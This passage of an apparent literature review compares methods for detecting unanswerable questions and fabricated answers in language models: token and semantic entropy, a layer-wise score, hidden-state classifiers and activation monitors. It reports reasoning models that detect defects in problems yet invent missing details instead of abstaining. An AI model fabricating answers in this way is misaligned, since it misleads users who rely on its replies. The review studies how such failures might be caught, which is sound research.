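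The lookup helps because entropy was higher for real citations than for invented ones. A model can fluently write an invented reference in a familiar format, while the details of a real one are harder to retrieve. A rule that flags high entropy would therefore send the real citations for checking first.

The 75.8% figure also makes the AUROC of 0.757 harder to interpret. Even if the models answered all 400 answerable questions correctly, at least 206 of the 400 responses to unanswerable questions must have been abstentions. The AUROC calculation groups these with the fabrications, so it doesn't show whether entropy was high because models invented answers or because they worded their abstentions differently. The paper also contradicts itself, describing fabrications as higher in entropy in one plot and lower in another.

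Mason and Anand expect the signal to weaken as models learn to decline unanswerable questions, because their refusals tend to have low entropy.

### A proof about two possible worlds

The same paper proves a limit on what any model can do from the question alone. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay, and the study exists in world A but not in world B. Mason and Anand call a model epistemically honest if it gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε in world A and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε in world B, where ε is the allowed failure rate.

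The model sees the same question in both worlds, so it has the same distribution of responses. Answering and abstaining are different responses, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. But honesty in both worlds requires

P(correct answer) + P(abstention) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

The right-hand side is 1.8 when ε = 0.1 and exceeds 1 for every ε below 0.5, so no such model exists. The proof holds for models of any size or architecture and has been machine-checked in Lean.

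The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the model is identical in both worlds. A widely discussed study would affect the training data, and therefore the model's parameters, so the argument applies best to obscure studies and to those published after training ended.

It also assumes that the model receives no other information. A search could return the study in world A and nothing in world B, which would let the model respond differently. Mason and Anand accept this but add a second theorem about training. If a supervisor lacks the resources to check a plausible claim, it gives the claim the same reward in both worlds, so training on that reward can't make the model behave differently between them. They apply this theorem to supervision of systems in use, not to training data that people have had time to verify.

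The third assumption is in the definition of honesty, which counts abstaining as a failure whenever an answer exists. "I have no reliable information about this study" could be true in both worlds, yet it counts as a failure in world A. The proof therefore shows that a model which abstains on questions like this will miss some answers, not that a model must fabricate. Missing some answers is a tradeoff of calibrated abstention.

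Token entropy can't overcome this limit. If the model and the question are the same in both worlds, so are the token probabilities and therefore the entropy. Entropy can help only when it is compared across different questions, some of which the model has learned more about than others.

### Two peaks in the entropy of answers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, present a more favourable case for entropy. One model writes questions for a smaller model, and a program measures the entropy of each answer. The question writer's reward is the size of the change in entropy from one answer to the next. Across more than 2,000 responses, entropy had two clear peaks, one at 40 or below and the other at 170 or above, with only about 20% of responses in between. Wang and Lu interpret the lower peak as answers to questions inside the smaller model's knowledge,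 and the higher peak as answers to questions outside it.

This result is partly circular. The reward favours questions that make entropy jump, so it encourages the writer to find extremes. In the published procedure, a run of questions also stops once entropy falls below a threshold, which makes low values more common. Entropy also determines the labels, since a question counts as inside the model's knowledge if its entropy is at most 40 and outside if it is at least 170. Only a separate check of the answers could show that the labels were wrong.

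Length probably also contributes to the peaks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy at one position can't exceed 16.6 bits, so a score near 200 must be a sum over many positions. One of the low-entropy questions is which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War, which takes only a few words to answer. A high-entropy question about the challenges telemedicine might face invites a long list, and it can be answered.

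Wang and Lu also ran a non-circular test, comparing entropy with other scores on three sets of questions written by people. The table gives the percentage of each kind of question that the method handled correctly.

| Question set | Entropy, answerable | Entropy, unanswerable | Stated confidence, answerable | Stated confidence, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknown Questions | 61.4 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 15.9 |
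| SelfAware | 76.7 | 56.5 | 99.0 | 20.8 |
| Infeasible Benchmark | 80.1 | 60.3 | 96.1 | 30.2 |

Entropy caught far more unanswerable questions than stated confidence did, but it did worse on answerable ones. Part of this difference may come from where each threshold was set, since a stricter threshold on stated confidence would also catch more. Averaging the percentages for the two kinds of question puts entropy ahead by 7 to 14 points. Entropy also beat the best of the other six methods on each set, by 4 to 11 points. These results are evidence for entropy, but the models tested, two versions of ChatGLM and a 7-billion-parameter Llama, are small and old.

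The type of unanswerable question may explain why entropy does well in some studies and badly in others. Wagner tested Gemma 2 2B on questions about real and invented countries. Output confidence, based on token probabilities and first-token entropy, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model's output was less confident for countries it recognized as fictional. On CREPE, whose false premises come from real users, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.58 for all five models he tested. Three-quarters of Mason and Anand's unanswerable questions involved something invented, which may have improved entropy's results there, despite the reversal on citations.

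### A measure summed over the model's layers

Most uncertainty measures use only the output of a language model's last layer. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, use all the layers to assess whether a supplied passage contains the answer to a question.

At each layer ℓ, they convert the model's internal state into token probabilities and measure how predictable the words of the question are, first without the passage and then with it. The score is the sum of the differences:

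LI = Σ [H_ℓ(question, no passage) − H_ℓ(question, with passage)]

H_ℓ is the average of −log₂ p over the tokens in the question. If the passage lowers this average from 6.0 to 5.9 bits at one layer, that layer adds 0.1 to the score. If the passage makes the question less predictable at a layer, that layer subtracts from the score. The calculation doesn't use the answer's tokens, so it can be done before the model responds.

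This measure distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than semantic entropy, P(True) and token entropy did on three sets of questions about passages, with equal numbers of each kind. Semantic entropy did poorly despite its good record at detecting wrong answers. The new measure adds between 1% and 16% to the computation needed to process the question once. The version of semantic entropy in the comparison took about 100 times as much computation as a single pass.

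Kim and colleagues also gave the model 100 examples, asked whether it was certain, and averaged the score for each type of response.

| Response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct abstention on an unanswerable question | 0.509 |
| Correct answer | 0.467 |
| Needless abstention on an answerable question | 0.093 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 0.019 |
| Fabricated answer to an unanswerable question | −0.058 |

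A measure of appropriate behaviour should produce this ordering, since justified abstentions score about as high as correct answers and needless abstentions score low. But this ordering conflicts with the measure's stated purpose. The questions on which the model correctly abstained have the highest scores, so a rule that treats low scores as a sign of an unanswerable question would miss them.

The evidence is also weak because the 100 examples are divided among five kinds of response. The gap between 0.509 and 0.467 could easily be chance, and averages don't show how much the groups overlap. A different prompt, which asked whether the question was answerable, gave averages of 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones.

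A further comparison, with single-layer classifiers, is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues report 56% accuracy for their measure on Natural Questions with no added instruction in the prompt, and 17% for a classifier that used the first layer. Reversing that classifier's predictions would make it 83% accurate, far better than the proposed measure, so the baseline may contain a mistake.

### Answerability in hidden states

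Classifiers trained on a model's hidden states (its internal activations) have been the most accurate at identifying unanswerable questions. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained such classifiers for three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. For each question set, they trained a linear classifier on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the response. The table gives F1 scores for the smallest model, Flan-T5.

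| Question set | Model's own replies | Replies after a hint that some questions have no answer | Classifier, without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |

The classifier found information that the model's ordinary replies did not reflect. But telling the model in the prompt that it could decline was almost as effective, so the lack of that instruction caused much of the original failure. Adding the hint also lowered the F1 score on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the models.

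Information in a hidden state may not affect what a model writes, so Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether it did by removing the part of the state that the classifier relied on. One model's F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model used at least some of this information.

Wagner's more recent experiment shows that these classifiers respond to answerability, not correctness. On Gemma 2 2B, the average answerability score was 0.90 for questions the model got right, 0.86 for those it got wrong and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. Across his five models, the AUROC for identifying unanswerable questions was 0.97 to 0.99. Classifiers that use hidden states to predict wrong answers, such as the correctness classifier of Phillips and colleagues, are much less accurate. Wagner's own version had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.88.

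The figures of 0.97 to 0.99 are too high to expect in ordinary use, because the wording of SelfAware's questions makes the unanswerable ones easy to spot. On CREPE, where all the questions come from the same online forum, the wording alone gave an AUROC of only 0.59.

| Method on CREPE | AUROC across five models |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
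| Asking whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |

The classifier still did best, but it would rank a sound question as more suspicious than one with a false premise more than a quarter of the time. When asked to check premises, one model wrongly challenged 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions the classifier flagged, the share of challenges that were justified tripled.

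A classifier may also learn to recognize only one reason a question can't be answered. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that the signal transferred well between question sets that shared a reason, such as missing information in a passage. In conversations where the user left out a detail, a program that only weighted the user's words did as well as the hidden-state classifier.

### When models detect a problem and answer anyway

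Information in a reasoning model doesn't always reach its final response. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematical problems with defects such as missing or contradictory facts. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they invented the missing details or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

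Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model would otherwise have run out of tokens, it could abstain correctly at one of these interruptions.

The title's claim that models err "knowingly" goes further than this evidence supports. By the end of its reasoning, a model has often written that information is missing, and a classifier could be detecting the effect of those words. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, which told the models that it was. The results do establish that signs of the defect were available before the model gave its final answer.

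Acting on those signs can improve a model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues used a classifier to monitor activations during reasoning, and prompted the model to consider abstaining when the classifier detected a defect. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, abstention rose from 21% to 74%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 70% to 67%. An existing method for ending reasoning early raised abstention to 56% without the classifier, so part of the gain may come from stopping sooner.

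At the interruptions, they measured the model's token-level confidence in the words "I don't know". This confidence was higher when the model went on to abstain correctly than when it failed. Correct abstention therefore went with more concentrated token probabilities, the opposite of what we would expect if high entropy were a sign of good judgement.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measured, before each response began, whether a model leaned towards answering or abstaining. This matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On unanswerable inputs, models still leaned towards answering 27% of the time, ranging from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model. So although this measure predicts whether a model will abstain, it doesn't reliably show whether the model should.

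Working with hidden states doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors either. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, altered three models' hidden states to make them more likely to say they didn't know an answer. They tested factual questions that the models got wrong in all six attempts. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when the wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, which is the kind of error that entropy misses.

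### Evidence for each target

Values in the table below are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. Results from different studies are not directly comparable, because the models and questions differ. "None" means that these comparisons provide no evidence for that cell. The last column is nearly empty because researchers usually label whether questions are answerable or whether answers are correct, and seldom compare justified abstentions with fabrications and needless abstentions.

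| Measure | Unanswerable question | Wrong response | Justified abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy or probability | 0.76 in Mason and Anand; 0.49–0.58 on CREPE in Wagner | 0.64–0.84 in Wagner | Averages only, in Liu and colleagues |
| Sequence entropy | 0.59 in Tomani and colleagues | 0.82 in Tomani and colleagues | None |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 in Tomani and colleagues | 0.85 on trivia in Tomani and colleagues; 0.58 on misconceptions in Cho and colleagues | None |
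| Stated confidence | 56–63% average score in Wang and Lu | 0.28–0.36 in Mason and Anand | None |
| Hedge words | 0.75 in Tomani and colleagues | 0.51 in Tomani and colleagues | None |
| P(IK) | 0.61–0.88 on SelfAware and 0.54–0.66 on CREPE in Wagner | None | None |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 on CREPE in Wagner | 0.57–0.79 for one model in Raveendran and colleagues | None |
| Sum over layers | Better than semantic entropy in Kim and colleagues | Averages only, in Kim and colleagues | Averages only, in Kim and colleagues |
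| Classifier on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 on SelfAware and 0.69–0.73 on CREPE in Wagner | 0.59–0.88 in Wagner | None |
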